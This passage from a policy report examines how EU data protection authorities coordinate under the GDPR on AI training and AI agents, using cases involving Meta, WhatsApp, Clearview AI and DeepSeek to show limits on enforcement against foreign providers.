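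| Ireland's talks on private messages, 2026 | Weeks | Several companies dropped a planned use of data | No decision to appeal |

Orders to stop, and court applications for them, work fastest on products already on the market. After the Garante's order, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline within a day and was making changes within a month. Fines are the slowest and, on this record, have changed products least.

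The Irish review times are not directly comparable, because they start when a company first mentions a plan, not when somebody intervenes. A review that takes eight months does less harm than a block that takes a day if nobody's data go into a model during the review. This matters especially for training, because a company cannot easily remove one person's messages from a finished model. Early talks probably work better for products still in development.

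The threat of a block probably makes the talks more effective. The DPC took X to court in 2024, which showed other companies based in Ireland that it was willing to do so. Meta had paused its AI training two months earlier when the DPC asked it to. A small authority without such a record might find companies less willing to change their plans in a private meeting.

Blocks have worked quickly when the authority could describe the remedy in a sentence, such as adding a form or no longer using certain posts. A condition for an agent that sometimes misunderstands its user would be harder to write, because the authority would have to decide how many misunderstandings to allow and how to measure them. A block could also do more damage to the agent's users than the four-week ChatGPT block did in 2023, because a travel company that has replaced its customer service desk with an agent, for example,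 cannot easily go that long without it.

### Commitments that no court has seen

The objection to Ireland's approach is that it produces rules without a decision that anyone can challenge. The DPC says that training on private messages breaks the GDPR. It may well be right, but no judge has heard the companies' arguments. They might have argued that users can consent for their own half of a conversation, or that identifying details could be removed first. Instead they gave way, perhaps because the feature was not worth a dispute with their lead authority. Privacy groups worry instead that the DPC accepts too little in return for a quick agreement, which they cannot check without seeing its text.

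The reviews do not give companies much certainty either, because a company may make every change the DPC recommends and still face an inquiry. The DPC says in its annual report that it "has not approved or found compliant" LinkedIn's training, though it considers further intervention unnecessary for now. Mason Hayes & Curran quotes a similar warning from the previous year, that engagement does not give "carte blanche or advance approval of plans to any organisation".

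The DPC argues that early engagement is the most effective path to innovation that respects privacy. The DPC is assessing its own work, but its formal cases support at least the point about speed. If it had instead opened an inquiry into training on private messages, and that inquiry had taken as long as TikTok's, it would have reached a decision around 2030, with the appeal still to come. It also could not have handled 180 products through inquiries, since it concluded four large-scale ones in a year.

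Users can also test the arrangement in court, because the commitments do not bind them. They can complain about LinkedIn's training and go to court if the DPC does not handle the complaint, or they can sue LinkedIn directly. A company that broke its commitment would also be easier to fine. A fine requires intention or negligence, and the company would struggle to deny both after its regulator had told it that the practice was illegal.

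On balance, the Irish approach seems justified for stopping a harmful plan before it starts, but less so for making rules for an industry. A start-up building an email agent in Lisbon or Warsaw took no part in the talks. It can read that training on private messages is forbidden, but not how the DPC treats summaries, memory or messages that a user deliberately forwards to the agent. The DPC could fix much of this by publishing the commitments with business secrets removed, so that lawyers for other companies could study them as American lawyers study the FTC's settlements.

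## How do national positions become one European rule, and when do they not?

The Irish and Spanish authorities have looked at similar agents and asked for different things. Before OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent, Ireland's DPC asked it for clearer notices, while Spain's AEPD advises organisations to keep a person in charge of any agent that combines untrusted input, sensitive data and automatic action. A company selling one agent across Europe may hear both messages. The authorities can address such differences under Articles 60 to 66 of the GDPR, which set out how they agree on a case, ask for a common opinion, settle a dispute or act in an emergency.

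### A complaint from Seville

Suppose a woman in Seville uses an email agent whose maker has its main EU establishment in Dublin. A stranger sends her a message with hidden instructions, and the agent forwards him letters from her hospital. She complains to Spain's AEPD. Ireland's DPC leads the case because the company's main establishment is there. The AEPD takes part as a "concerned" authority, as does any other authority whose residents the agent substantially affects.

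The DPC investigates first, and the GDPR sets no deadline for that stage. Under Article 60, it then sends a draft decision to the concerned authorities, who have four weeks to object. An objection must address whether the company broke the law or whether the planned measures are adequate, and show what risk the draft creates for people. If no authority objects in time, the draft binds them all.

The AEPD might object that an agent with access to hospital letters should never have been able to send mail without approval. If the DPC accepts this, it circulates a revised draft, and the other authorities have two weeks to respond. If it doesn't, it must refer the dispute to the EDPB under Article 65. The EDPB has one month to decide by a two-thirds majority, and can take a second month if the matter is complex. If it still hasn't decided, it has two more weeks to do so by simple majority, with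 the chair breaking a tie. The DPC then has one month to issue a final decision based on the EDPB's.

This is the most direct way for a Spanish recommendation to become a European rule. If the EDPB sided with the AEPD, the DPC would have to find that the missing approval step breached the duty of security, even if it disagreed. Other companies would then have good reason to expect the same finding.

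The fixed time limits after the first draft add up to about five months, but that excludes the time the lead authority takes to weigh objections and prepare the file. The whole process can take years, as it did in the WhatsApp case. The DPC opened its inquiry into WhatsApp's privacy notices in December 2018 and circulated a draft two years later, according to the CJEU's *GDPR* (2026), a press release on the later court case. The draft proposed a fine of €30 million to €50 million. Other authorities objected, and in July 2021 the EDPB found further breaches and told the DPC to reconsider the amount. The DPC then fined WhatsApp €225 million.

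### How often the authorities disagree openly

Formal disputes are rare. According to *Clarity in action*, the EDPB's annual report for 2025, the authorities started 1,299 procedures under Article 60 that year and reached 572 final decisions. They also sent each other 376 formal requests for help and about 4,200 voluntary ones, which means much of their cooperation happens by ordinary correspondence. The EDPB has settled ten disputes under Article 65 since 2018, none of them in 2025.

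The EDPB takes the empty year as a sign of growing consensus. That may be partly right, but an authority can also let a draft pass because it has no time to fight it. The procedure also starts only when there is a draft, and the DPC's pre-launch reviews end in recommendations, so other authorities have nothing to object to. The AEPD had no formal opportunity to ask for an approval step in ChatGPT Agent, because the DPC never proposed a decision about it. The DPC does consult its counterparts informally, and says in its statement of 4 December that it will assess agents "in cooperation with its peer EU/EEA data protection authorities". But the companies negotiated their commitments on private messages with the DPC alone, and no other authority has had to vote on them.

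National authorities can disagree even about whether to examine a complaint, as they did in the most recent dispute. The privacy group noyb complained in Austria, on behalf of an individual, about the cookie banners of the Belgian broadcaster VRT. The Belgian authority, which led the case, wanted to dismiss the complaint as an abuse of the right to complain, and the Austrian authority objected. On 28 May 2026 the EDPB (2026) told the Belgian authority to examine the complaint on its merits.

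The Belgian authority's position followed from a ruling by its own court. In a very similar case, Belgium's Market Court had quashed one of the authority's decisions because the authority had not found an abuse, as the EDPB (2026) notes in its decision. That ruling conflicted with the view of the other European authorities. The Belgian DPA dates noyb's cookie campaign to 2021 and welcomes the EDPB's decision for the legal certainty it provides. It now has to investigate, write a new draft and send it to the other authorities, who may object again.

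### Acting alone for three months

Article 66 lets an authority, in exceptional circumstances, order measures on its own territory for up to three months without waiting for the lead authority. To keep them in place longer, it must ask the EDPB for an urgent opinion or an urgent binding decision, which the EDPB must adopt within two weeks of receiving a complete file.

Only two of these requests have led to an urgent binding decision, with opposite outcomes. In May 2021 Hamburg's authority banned Facebook from using German WhatsApp users' data for its own purposes. It asked the EDPB to extend the ban to all of Europe, but in July the EDPB declined and asked the DPC to investigate instead. In July 2023 Norway's authority banned Meta, Facebook's parent company, from using Norwegians' behaviour to target advertising at them without their consent. In October the EDPB agreed that final measures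 were necessary and instructed the DPC to impose them across the European Economic Area.

Norway had a much easier argument. The EDPB had already decided in 2022 that Meta lacked a legal ground for the practice, so Norway only had to show that Meta was still doing it. Hamburg was asking for a judgment on new facts within two weeks. An authority worried about an agent would be in Hamburg's position, because the EDPB has made no decision on agents that a company could be ignoring.

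### Ireland asks a question about AI

Under Article 64, the authorities must request an opinion from the EDPB before adopting certain measures, such as approving a multinational's internal rules for sending data abroad. The EDPB has issued 217 of these opinions since 2018, including 29 in 2025. Article 64(2) also allows any authority, the EDPB's chair or the European Commission to put a general question to the EDPB, which has eight weeks to reply and can add six more. Ireland's authority used this route to ask about AI training.

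Meta had planned to begin training its AI models on 26 June 2024, using the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users in Europe and relying on legitimate interest as its legal ground. noyb complained in eleven countries and asked the authorities to use the urgency procedure. On 14 June Meta agreed to the DPC's request to pause the plan.

On 4 September, the DPC asked the EDPB when an AI model counts as anonymous, whether companies can rely on legitimate interest to develop and use one, and what happens to a model trained illegally. The DPC could instead have opened an inquiry into Meta and circulated a draft decision. The EDPB adopted its answer, *Opinion 28/2024*, on 17 December and published it the next day.

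According to the EDPB, a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. A language model stores numbers, called weights, rather than a copy of its training text. But if a user asks about a minor local politician, the model may produce a home address that it picked up in training. A model is anonymous only if the likelihood of obtaining personal data about people in the training set is insignificant, whether by extraction or through ordinary use. The company must consider all the means that it or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data. Its evidence might include how it filtered the training data, what it did to limit memorisation, and how the model performed against known extraction attacks. Without such evidence, an authority may treat the weights as personal data.

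The EDPB said that legitimate interest can be a valid ground, and gave as examples a conversational agent that assists users and a system that detects cyberattacks. The company must still pass the usual test, and much depends on what people could reasonably expect. Someone who posts publicly on a social network and receives a clear notice is in a different position from someone whose details a stranger posted ten years ago. Safeguards that go beyond the legal minimum, such as a right to object without giving reasons, can allow a company to pass when it would otherwise fail.

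The EDPB distinguished three situations for a model that a developer trained illegally:

1. If the model still contains personal data and the same company goes on to use it, the authority must judge whether training and use are separate purposes, and how far the first breach taints the second.
2. If another company uses that model, it must make an appropriate assessment of whether the developer broke the law. For example, it should take notice if an authority or a court has already found a breach.
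3. If the developer has made the model anonymous before anyone uses it, the GDPR no longer covers the model itself, and the earlier breach should not affect its use. The GDPR still covers any new personal data that the model handles afterwards.

The second situation is the usual one for a company that builds an agent on somebody else's model. The travel company in the earlier example would have to ask its supplier how the model was trained and keep a record of the answer. How thorough its questions must be depends on the risk, and the EDPB set no minimum.

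The opinion leaves most decisions to national authorities. The EDPB didn't say whether any existing model is anonymous, or how small an "insignificant" likelihood must be. Mikołaj Barczentewicz of the International Center for Law & Economics considers the opinion notable for what it did not resolve, but still calls it the "de facto framework" for AI training (Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*). Both points seem right. A test of this kind is probably the best that dozens of authorities could agree on in fifteen weeks, and the EDPB could not have inspected every model in a general opinion.

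For agents, the larger gap is that the EDPB expressly did not examine special category data, impact assessments, data protection by design or automated decisions. Its opinion covers when a company may train a model on someone's posts, but not what the model may then do with that person's mailbox.

### Meta comes back

Meta announced on 14 April 2025 that it would go ahead, and said the EDPB had confirmed that its original approach was legal. That overstated the EDPB's opinion, which does not assess Meta's plans. The opinion does say that a company *may* have a legitimate interest in training a model, and that was enough for Meta to return to the DPC.

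The DPC set out its position on 21 May. After the DPC and other European authorities had commented on the plans, Meta had improved its notices, given people more time and a simpler form to object, and added measures to remove identifying details. Meta also had to report in October on how well its safeguards were working. The DPC took no step to stop the training, which was due to start on 27 May.

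Hamburg's authority disagreed. Meta's German subsidiary is in Hamburg, and the authority began an urgency procedure under Article 66, seeking to ban training on German users' data for three months. Meanwhile, a consumer association from North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an injunction.

The Cologne court refused on 23 May, after hearing from the Hamburg commissioner. On a summary examination, it found that Meta had a legitimate interest and no less intrusive way to pursue it as effectively. The posts were already public and search engines could find them. Meta had announced its plans in 2024, and users could object or make their posts private. The court noted that its view matched the DPC's.

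Sensitive data were the hardest point, because a public post can mention someone else's illness. In *GC and Others* (2019), the Court of Justice ruled that a search engine does not have to check every page for sensitive data in advance, but must act once the person concerned asks. The Cologne court applied similar reasoning to Meta's training data. Fourteen months later, the EDPB was more cautious in its draft guidelines on web scraping. It accepted that the 2019 ruling "can be relevant" when a developer collects sensitive data incidentally, but only case by case and only if the developer has taken measures to avoid collecting and spreading such data.

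Hamburg dropped its urgency procedure on 27 May, the day the training began. The authority said that a Germany-only measure was not the right way to settle a disagreement about a Europe-wide practice. It had lost a similar argument before the EDPB in 2021, and this time a German court also disagreed with it.

The pause had lasted eleven and a half months. The DPC asked its question after almost three months, the EDPB took another three and a half to answer, and training started more than five months after that. This is quick for a European procedure, but a new generation of AI models replaces the last one in about the same time. An authority that used the same route for agents would therefore get its answer about products that companies had already changed.

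Meta trained on the same terms in every EU country, although nobody had adopted a binding decision. This outcome depended on the lead authority's restraint, on an opinion that left the authority discretion, and on a regional court in Cologne that was bound by neither. If the court had granted the injunction, Meta would have had to exclude German users' data while it continued to train on French users' data.

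### What binds whom

| Text | Effect on the authorities | Effect on a company | Where a company can challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDPB guidelines | The authorities usually follow them | No direct duty | Only through a dispute about a decision that relies on them |
| EDPB opinion (Article 64) | They must take "utmost account" of it, and an authority that departs from it may face a binding decision | No direct duty | Not in the EU courts, according to the General Court |
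| EDPB binding decision (Articles 65 and 66) | They must carry it out and cannot change the result | Changes its legal position before the national decision arrives | The EU's General Court |
| Final decision by a national authority | Binds the concerned authorities that accepted the draft | Binding and enforceable | The courts of that authority's country |

Guidelines matter more in practice than the table might suggest. Of the 18 authorities that replied to the EDPB's survey for 2025, most said they publish its guidelines unmodified, and only a few rely purely on national versions. The data omnibus, the pending reform of the GDPR, may strengthen the guidelines further. A company that ignores them breaks no law by doing so, but it risks an authority reading the GDPR as the EDPB does.

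WhatsApp challenged the European Data Protection Board's 2021 decision, but the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, dismissed the case in December 2022. It reasoned that the decision was only an intermediate step and that WhatsApp should challenge the Irish fine in the Irish courts. The Court of Justice overturned that ruling on 10 February 2026. It found that the decision directly concerned WhatsApp because it set out the board's final position and left the authorities no discretion. The General Court now has to examine the substance of the case. By then, more than seven years after the Irish Data Protection Commission opened its inquiry, no EU court had ruled on whether WhatsApp broke the rules.

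Companies can therefore challenge the EDPB's findings before the General Court and the national decision before national courts. WSGR Data Advisor's *Court of Justice of the European Union Confirms Judicial Review* (2026), a law firm's analysis, predicts such "dual-track litigation". If the EDPB ever ruled on the Seville complaint, the company could go to court in Luxembourg to contest the need for an approval step and in Dublin to contest the size of its fine. This is fairer to companies, since a body with that much power should be open to review, but the first binding decision on an agent would probably stay in dispute for years.

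Meta brought the other case, against an EDPB opinion. After the Norwegian affair, Meta had begun to offer Europeans a choice between paying for a subscription and accepting targeted advertising. The Dutch, Norwegian and Hamburg authorities asked the EDPB about such models, and it concluded in *Opinion 8/2024* that in most cases a large platform cannot obtain valid consent by offering only those two options. Meta asked the General Court to annul the opinion and award it damages. The court refused both in April 2025, holding that an opinion "does not produce binding legal effects" (quoted by Barczentewicz). Meta appealed that July, accusing the court of "contradictory and insufficient reasoning" (MLex's *Meta's appeal over 'consent or pay' rejection published by top EU Court* (2025)). The appeal was still pending in June 2026.

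Barczentewicz objects that the EU courts can review the EDPB's rare binding decisions, but not the guidelines and opinions that have most of the practical effect. A company can contest a national decision that follows an opinion, and the Cologne judges examined the legality of Meta's training for themselves. But to get that chance, a company must first go ahead with a practice that the EDPB considers illegal. Few start-ups would take that risk, so for them an opinion probably works much like a binding rule.

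### What the EDPB has done about agents

The EDPB has no common position on agents. Its *Work Programme 2026–2027* (2026), adopted on 11 February 2026, lists guidelines on subjects from children's data to blockchain, but none on agents. The AEPD published its guide a week later. In the programme, the EDPB promises to keep aligning national and EDPB guidance where they are inconsistent, and it planned a form on its website for reporting such conflicts. A company could use that form to ask whether the Spanish Rule of 2 applies in Ireland, but the EDPB has not promised an answer within any fixed time.

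The EDPB text that comes closest to covering AI agents is a report on the privacy risks of large language models, which the independent expert Isabel Barberá wrote for it in April 2025. One of the report's three worked examples is an AI assistant that manages a person's travel and schedule. The EDPB publishes such reports to help the authorities but does not adopt them as its own view, so the report is not binding, though it may influence what inspectors look for.

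The scraping guidelines are further along. The EDPB adopted a draft on 7 July 2026 and took comments until 30 October, according to *EDPB tells AI developers to avoid sites that block scraping with robots.txt* (Rijo, 2026). They cover private companies that collect personal data from the internet, or reuse a collection someone else has made, to train generative AI. They don't cover an agent that reads twenty hotel websites to find a room with a wheelchair ramp, because it extracts data to complete a task. They also don't cover an organisation's use of its own data, which excludes most of what an agent finds in a customer service inbox.

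After the Italian authority blocked ChatGPT in 2023, while others were considering cases of their own, the EDPB set up an enforcement task force so that authorities could share information. In 2025 it extended the task force's remit from ChatGPT to generative AI in general. The authorities share information through it only about companies with no establishment in Europe, which leaves out most large makers of agents, since Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all have establishments in Ireland. The task force also has no power to decide cases.

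The EDPB is also writing joint guidelines with the European Commission, including its AI Office, on how the GDPR and the AI Act interact, and has promised to publish them in 2026. These could matter more for agents than any other EDPB project, because both laws require human oversight of some of the same systems. A bank's lending agent, for example, may need a human reviewer under Article 22 of the GDPR and a human overseer under the AI Act. Unless the guidelines make clear whether one person can fill both roles, the bank may have to guess or hire two people.

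### Where the authorities still differ

Germany's data protection authorities disagree among themselves. There are 18 of them, with one for the federal government, two that divide the work in Bavaria, and one for each of the other fifteen states. State authorities supervise most private companies, so a firm in Munich and a firm in Hamburg answer to different regulators for the same agent. The authorities' conference passes joint resolutions, but these do not bind its members. Germany has one vote in the EDPB. In 2025, the governing parties agreed to concentrate company supervision in the federal authority.

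In a July 2024 discussion paper, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that large language models contain no personal data. A model breaks text into fragments, called tokens, and stores mathematical relations between them, so in the authority's view the weights hold no information about any identifiable person. It concluded that storing a model is not processing personal data, that people can demand access or correction only for a system's inputs and outputs and not for the model itself, and that a company may use a model even if its developer trained it illegally.

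Hamburg's argument has some appeal, because nobody can open a file of weights and find a particular person in it. But people can sometimes extract whole passages of training text with the right prompts, and a law that protects information about people should not depend on how a machine encodes it. Five months later the EDPB rejected the argument as a general rule, and accepted Hamburg's conclusion only for models that pass the EDPB's test of anonymity. Hamburg's paper can still influence decisions, because the opinion leaves each authority to apply the test, and an authority that starts from Hamburg's premise will probably find more models anonymous than one that doesn't.

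The dispute over whether model weights are personal data affects anyone who runs an agent on a downloaded model. If they are, a company that keeps the model on its own servers has duties towards everyone whose data the model has memorised, including people it has never dealt with. Otherwise, its duties begin when the agent first processes personal data, such as an email. Either way, the GDPR applies in full to the agent's memory, which is an ordinary store of facts about people, so an authority concerned mainly with agents could leave the dispute about weights aside.

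Some authorities prefer to act before consulting the others. Italy blocked ChatGPT this way, and did the same to the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in January 2025. The Dutch authority published its own warning about OpenClaw. The IAPP noted in February 2026 that national authorities were starting to issue their own advice on agents. Early moves produce ideas that other authorities can copy, and the EDPB might never have formed its task force without the Italian block. But companies then have to follow about thirty regulators in more than twenty languages.

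Ireland's DPC took the EDPB to court over three 2022 decisions that overruled it on Meta's advertising and told it to investigate Meta's use of sensitive data afresh. The DPC argued that the EDPB had no power to direct its investigations, but the General Court dismissed all three actions on 29 January 2025. The other authorities can now make a reluctant lead authority investigate a case further, but only once it has produced a draft decision.

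Some authorities also fine far more often than others. Germany imposed 499 fines in 2025, Spain 324 and Sweden three, according to the EDPB. Population and national procedure explain some of the difference, but a small company that deploys an agent carelessly is more likely to be fined in Spain than in Sweden.

### The new rules on procedure

The EU has tried to speed up cross-border cases, the slowest part of this process. Regulation (EU) 2025/2518, adopted on 26 November 2025, adds procedural rules for these cases and applies from 2 April 2027. It does not change companies' duties under the GDPR.

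The main change in the GDPR procedural regulation is a deadline for the lead authority, which must normally present a draft decision within 15 months and can extend this by 12 months in the most complex cases. A simpler procedure for straightforward cases has a limit of 12 months. The DPC's TikTok inquiry took about four years to reach a final decision. The lead authority must also send the other authorities an early summary of the key issues, so that they can raise disagreements before it drafts a decision.

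Complainants also benefit, because all authorities will have to apply the same conditions when they decide whether a complaint is admissible. This should prevent some disputes like the one over VRT. Companies and complainants both get a right to comment at set points in the procedure. An authority may close a case early if the company has fixed the problem and the complainant does not object. Early closure would suit many complaints about agents, such as a request to delete a false memory. But it would also remove cases that might have produced a general rule, much as the DPC's private talks do.

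The EDPB has planned guidelines on early resolution and the urgency procedure, and an update to its Article 60 guidelines. In November 2025 it adopted a plan to get the authorities ready in time.

Cases handled under the new deadline will probably come too late to settle the rules for agents before the AI Act does. If an authority opened an ordinary cross-border case on the first day of the new regime, its draft decision would be due in July 2028, seven months after the AI Act's main duties begin, or in July 2029 with the extension. Any one authority could get an answer sooner by asking the EDPB a general question about agents under Article 64(2), as the DPC did for training. On the timetable of *Opinion 28/2024*, a request in January 2027 would produce an answer by the spring.

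## Can a European authority reach an agent provider based abroad?

The procedures EU data protection authorities use to agree on a case work best when the company has an office in the EU. Many companies that could offer AI agents to Europeans have no such office. The GDPR can still apply to them, but an authority also needs some way to make a company in Toronto or Hangzhou pay a fine or change its product.

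### When the GDPR applies to a foreign company

Under Article 3, a company with an establishment in the EU must follow the GDPR whenever it processes personal data in the context of that establishment's activities, even if its servers are elsewhere. The establishment can be modest. In *Google Spain* (2014), a case under the GDPR's predecessor, the Court of Justice held that a Spanish subsidiary selling advertising was enough to bring Google's Californian search engine under EU law. Having one employee in Europe is not enough by itself, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB adopts final version of guidelines on territorial scope of the GDPR*, because the processing must also be connected with that employee's work.

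A company with no EU establishment comes under the GDPR if it offers goods or services to people in the EU, whether or not they pay, or if it monitors their behaviour there. Their location matters, not their citizenship. The company must also be targeting them intentionally, as HSF Kramer's *EDPB adopts final guidelines on GDPR extra-territoriality* (2019) explains. A Canadian website does not meet this test merely because someone in Porto finds it, but it probably would if it had prices in euros and a Portuguese version.

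In both situations, Article 27 normally requires the company to appoint a representative in the EU as a contact point for authorities and for the people whose data the company handles. An authority cannot fine the representative in the company's place. According to the EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2018 on the territorial scope of the GDPR* (2019), a representative is liable only for its own few duties, such as keeping records and supplying information.

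Appointing a representative does not create an establishment, so the company still has no lead authority. Every national authority can investigate it, fine it and ban its processing on that authority's territory, without waiting for the Irish authority to act. In theory, this leaves the company worse off than a competitor with an Irish office, because it could face thirty investigations instead of one.

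### The fines on Clearview AI

Clearview AI, an American company, collects photographs of faces from public websites and social networks and converts each face into a numerical code. A customer uploads a picture and receives similar faces with related data from a database of tens of billions of images, according to the summary of the British Upper Tribunal's 2025 judgment in *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc*. Clearview offered nothing to the Europeans in its database, so the authorities relied on the rule about monitoring.

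| Country | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | €20 million fine and a ban, early 2022 | No known payment |
| United Kingdom | £7.5 million fine and an enforcement notice, May 2022 | Still in litigation at the end of 2025 |
| Greece | €20 million fine and a ban, July 2022 | No known payment |
| France | €20 million fine and an order to stop, October 2022; another €5.2 million in 2023 for ignoring the order | No known payment |
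| Netherlands | €30.5 million fine and four orders, May 2024 | Unpaid in mid-2025 |

The four EU countries' original fines against Clearview total €90.5 million. In 2023, Austria's authority also found the practice illegal but did not fine the company. When the Dutch authority announced its decision in September 2024, it said the earlier penalties did not seem to have changed Clearview's conduct, according to SiliconANGLE (2024).

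The Dutch decision on Clearview shows that an authority can establish violations without the company's cooperation. The authority found that Clearview had no legal ground for its database, processed biometric data illegally, ignored two people who asked for their data and had no EU representative (EDPB, *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview*). Clearview did not object, and so lost the right to appeal (Privacy Laws & Business, *Netherlands’ DPA fines Clearview AI €30.5 million*). It told the press that the decision was unlawful and "unenforceable" (Tech Monitor). In mid-2025 it still had not paid the fine, and a further penalty of €5.1 million for continuing the violations was accruing, according to a later update to Werner (2024), *Dutch DPA Fines Clearview AI €30.5 Million for Illegal Data Collection*.

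Clearview may be wrong about the law, but European authorities have so far been unable to enforce it against the company, which has no bank account or office in Europe. An authority could ask an American court for help, but the model law that many US states use for recognising foreign money judgments excludes fines and penalties.

### Does the law even apply?

Clearview challenged its British fine in court. In October 2023 the First-tier Tribunal cancelled the fine because Clearview served only police and national security bodies outside the UK and the EU, and their contractors (DLA Piper's *ICO v Clearview* (2025)). The tribunal considered such work outside the scope of data protection law.

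The ICO appealed and won on three of its four grounds in October 2025. The Upper Tribunal held that having foreign police forces as customers does not exempt a private company from the GDPR. It also held that using software to collect, sort and store information about people for possible later use can count as "monitoring", even if no human watches them. The GDPR also covers a company whose processing relates to monitoring by someone else, such as its customers.

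This is a British ruling, so EU courts don't have to follow it, but it interprets the EU's text as well as the UK's. It is also useful to any authority dealing with agents, since much of what agents do is collect data automatically for later use.

The ruling came almost three and a half years after the fine, according to 5 Essex Chambers' *The Data Brief*, and did not decide whether Clearview broke the law. The case went back to the first tribunal, and in December 2025 Clearview obtained permission to challenge the ruling in the Court of Appeal, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). Even if the ICO won completely, it would still have to collect the money from a company in New York, a problem its Dutch counterpart also has.

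### Directors and customers

The chairman of the Dutch authority, Aleid Wolfsen, announced that it would investigate whether Clearview's directors were personally liable. Wolfsen considers them liable if they know that the company is breaking the GDPR, have the authority to stop it and fail to do so (Biometric Update's *Dutch data regulator fines Clearview AI €30M, wants personal liability for CEO*). Pursuing directors has practical appeal because they may travel to Europe or own a flat there, even if the company never opens an office. No fine on a director has become public. In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers.

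Wolfsen also warned Dutch organisations that using Clearview is illegal and could bring heavy fines. This threat is much more credible, because a Dutch organisation cannot ignore the Dutch authority. Sweden's authority had already fined the Swedish police in 2021 for using Clearview. But pressure on customers protects Europeans only from searches by European users. Their photographs remain in the database, and police forces elsewhere can still search them.

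### DeepSeek and the Italian ban

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, became widely known in January 2025, when its chatbot was for a time the most downloaded iPhone app. Unlike Clearview, it offered Europeans a service.

The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, asked DeepSeek for information on 28 January 2025. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and had no plans to, that the GDPR did not apply to it, and that it had removed its app from the Italian app stores. On 30 January the Garante ordered DeepSeek to stop processing the data of people in Italy, finding that the company had no EU representative, published its privacy policy only in English and stored users' data in China without the safeguards the law requires (Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025)).

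The website still worked that day for Italians who already had an account. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (2026), a study of how regulators dealt with the company, reports that the ban was in force a year later. DeepSeek had told Italy's privacy regulator that it was not in the country. Fifteen months later, in April 2026, the Italian competition and consumer authority, AGCM (2026), announced that the company had committed to showing permanent warnings in Italian that its answers may be wrong.

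### Asking the app stores

Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek in May 2025 to withdraw its app from the German stores, stop sending data to China, or meet the legal conditions for those transfers. DeepSeek did not comply. Kamp could have fined it but decided not to, because she could not have enforced the fine in China, according to Matussek's *Apple, Google told DeepSeek app is illegal in Germany*.

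Instead, Kamp used the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms that lets anybody report illegal content to the company hosting it. On 27 June she reported the DeepSeek app to Apple and Google, arguing that sending Germans' data to China breached Article 46 of the GDPR (BlnBDI's *Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection notifies Apple and Google in Germany* (2025)). Both companies refused to block the app. The authority said it would complain to them and might then turn to an out-of-court dispute body (BlnBDI's annual report, *Jahresbericht 2025*).

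A report of this kind requires the platform to consider the matter, but leaves the decision to the platform. Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* objects that this makes Apple and Google judges of complicated privacy disputes, and that an app could be illegal in one country and acceptable in the next. The legal question was also open to argument because, as IAPP's *DeepSeek and the China data question* points out, Europeans send their data straight to DeepSeek in China, with no European company in between to export it. Berlin's case concerned DeepSeek's later transfer of the data to Chinese processors. That may well answer the objection, but an app store's complaints team cannot easily check it.

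The Italian findings might have made a better report, because anyone can see that a privacy notice is missing or that a company has named no representative.

### What DeepSeek did change

European pressure had some effect. After the Greek authority intervened, DeepSeek appointed a representative in Vienna (Pulse-Z's *Too much data, too little protection*). It also added a section for Europeans to its privacy policy.

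South Korea got DeepSeek to change more, and faster. The company suspended downloads there in February 2025. The Korean regulator found that DeepSeek had sent user data to three companies in China and one in the United States without consent (Radio Free Asia, *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas*, 2025). It told DeepSeek to find a legal ground for sending data abroad and delete the prompts it had already sent (Korea JoongAng Daily, *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information*, 2025). DeepSeek added age checks, published a Korean privacy policy and accepted some of the recommendations. Downloads resumed after about two months (Asia Business Daily, *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*).

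*DeepSeek One Year Later* attributes the difference between regions to enforcement leverage, mechanisms for holding the company accountable, and market incentives. It adds that DeepSeek may have chosen to deal with the regulators that suited it, or may have been a start-up with too few staff to deal with them all at once. Another explanation is that DeepSeek could get back into the Korean app stores by working through the regulator's list. In Europe, satisfying the Italian authority would not have ended the German case.

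### A browser agent from Toronto

Suppose a company in Toronto with no EU office sells a browser agent, a program that reads web pages and fills in forms for its user. The company advertises in French and German and charges €15 a month. Élodie, in Lyon, downloads the agent and asks it to find her a flat. The agent reads reviews of a landlord called Bernard, who has never heard of the company.

Élodie's case is the easy one because the company offers her a service. The GDPR therefore covers what it does with her data, including her browsing history and logins.

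Bernard's position is weaker because the rule on offering services covers the data of the people the company offers them to, and the company has offered him nothing. On the wording of Article 3, his protection depends on whether the company monitors him. Reading one review without storing it would hardly count. If the company keeps what its agents find and lets later users search a file on each landlord, it comes close to the British definition of monitoring. The same is true if the user is in Toronto and only Bernard is in France.

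The French authority, the CNIL, could fine the Toronto company, but it would probably wait as long for the money as it has for Clearview's. It could ask Apple and Google to remove the app, but they might refuse, and Élodie could still download the agent from the company's website. The authorities have a better option if the agent runs on a cloud company's servers in Frankfurt. The cloud company is a processor with an EU establishment, so the authority responsible for it can order it to stop the processing, and the cloud company has far more to lose by refusing than the Toronto company does.

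Now suppose Élodie works for a letting agency in Lyon and uses the agent to vet landlords and tenants. The agency has an establishment in France and is the controller, so the GDPR covers everything it has the agent do, including reading about Bernard. The CNIL can order the agency to switch the agent off. Such an order would give the company in Toronto a commercial reason to change its product if it wants other French agencies as customers.

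Reed and colleagues propose duties on developers, which would ease the burden on the letting agency. But a duty on a developer in Toronto would be as hard to enforce as the fines on Clearview unless the agency's contract also required the developer to comply.

### When the power is real

An authority can act directly against a company with offices, staff or money in the EU, such as Google, Meta, Microsoft or OpenAI. To reach a provider with none of these, it depends on other companies. A cloud provider or business customer in the EU must obey an order addressed to it. An app store has its own obligations under the Digital Services Act, but it does not have to remove an app because a data protection authority sends it a notice.

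A company's plans in Europe may matter as much as its assets there. Like Clearview, OpenAI had no EU establishment when the Garante blocked ChatGPT, but it complied quickly. It had paying subscribers in Italy and wanted to keep selling in Europe, whereas Clearview no longer had European customers to lose. A foreign company that wants to sell agents to European businesses is therefore likely to comply as OpenAI did, while one that offers a free agent and earns its money elsewhere has less reason to.

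### Agents without a provider

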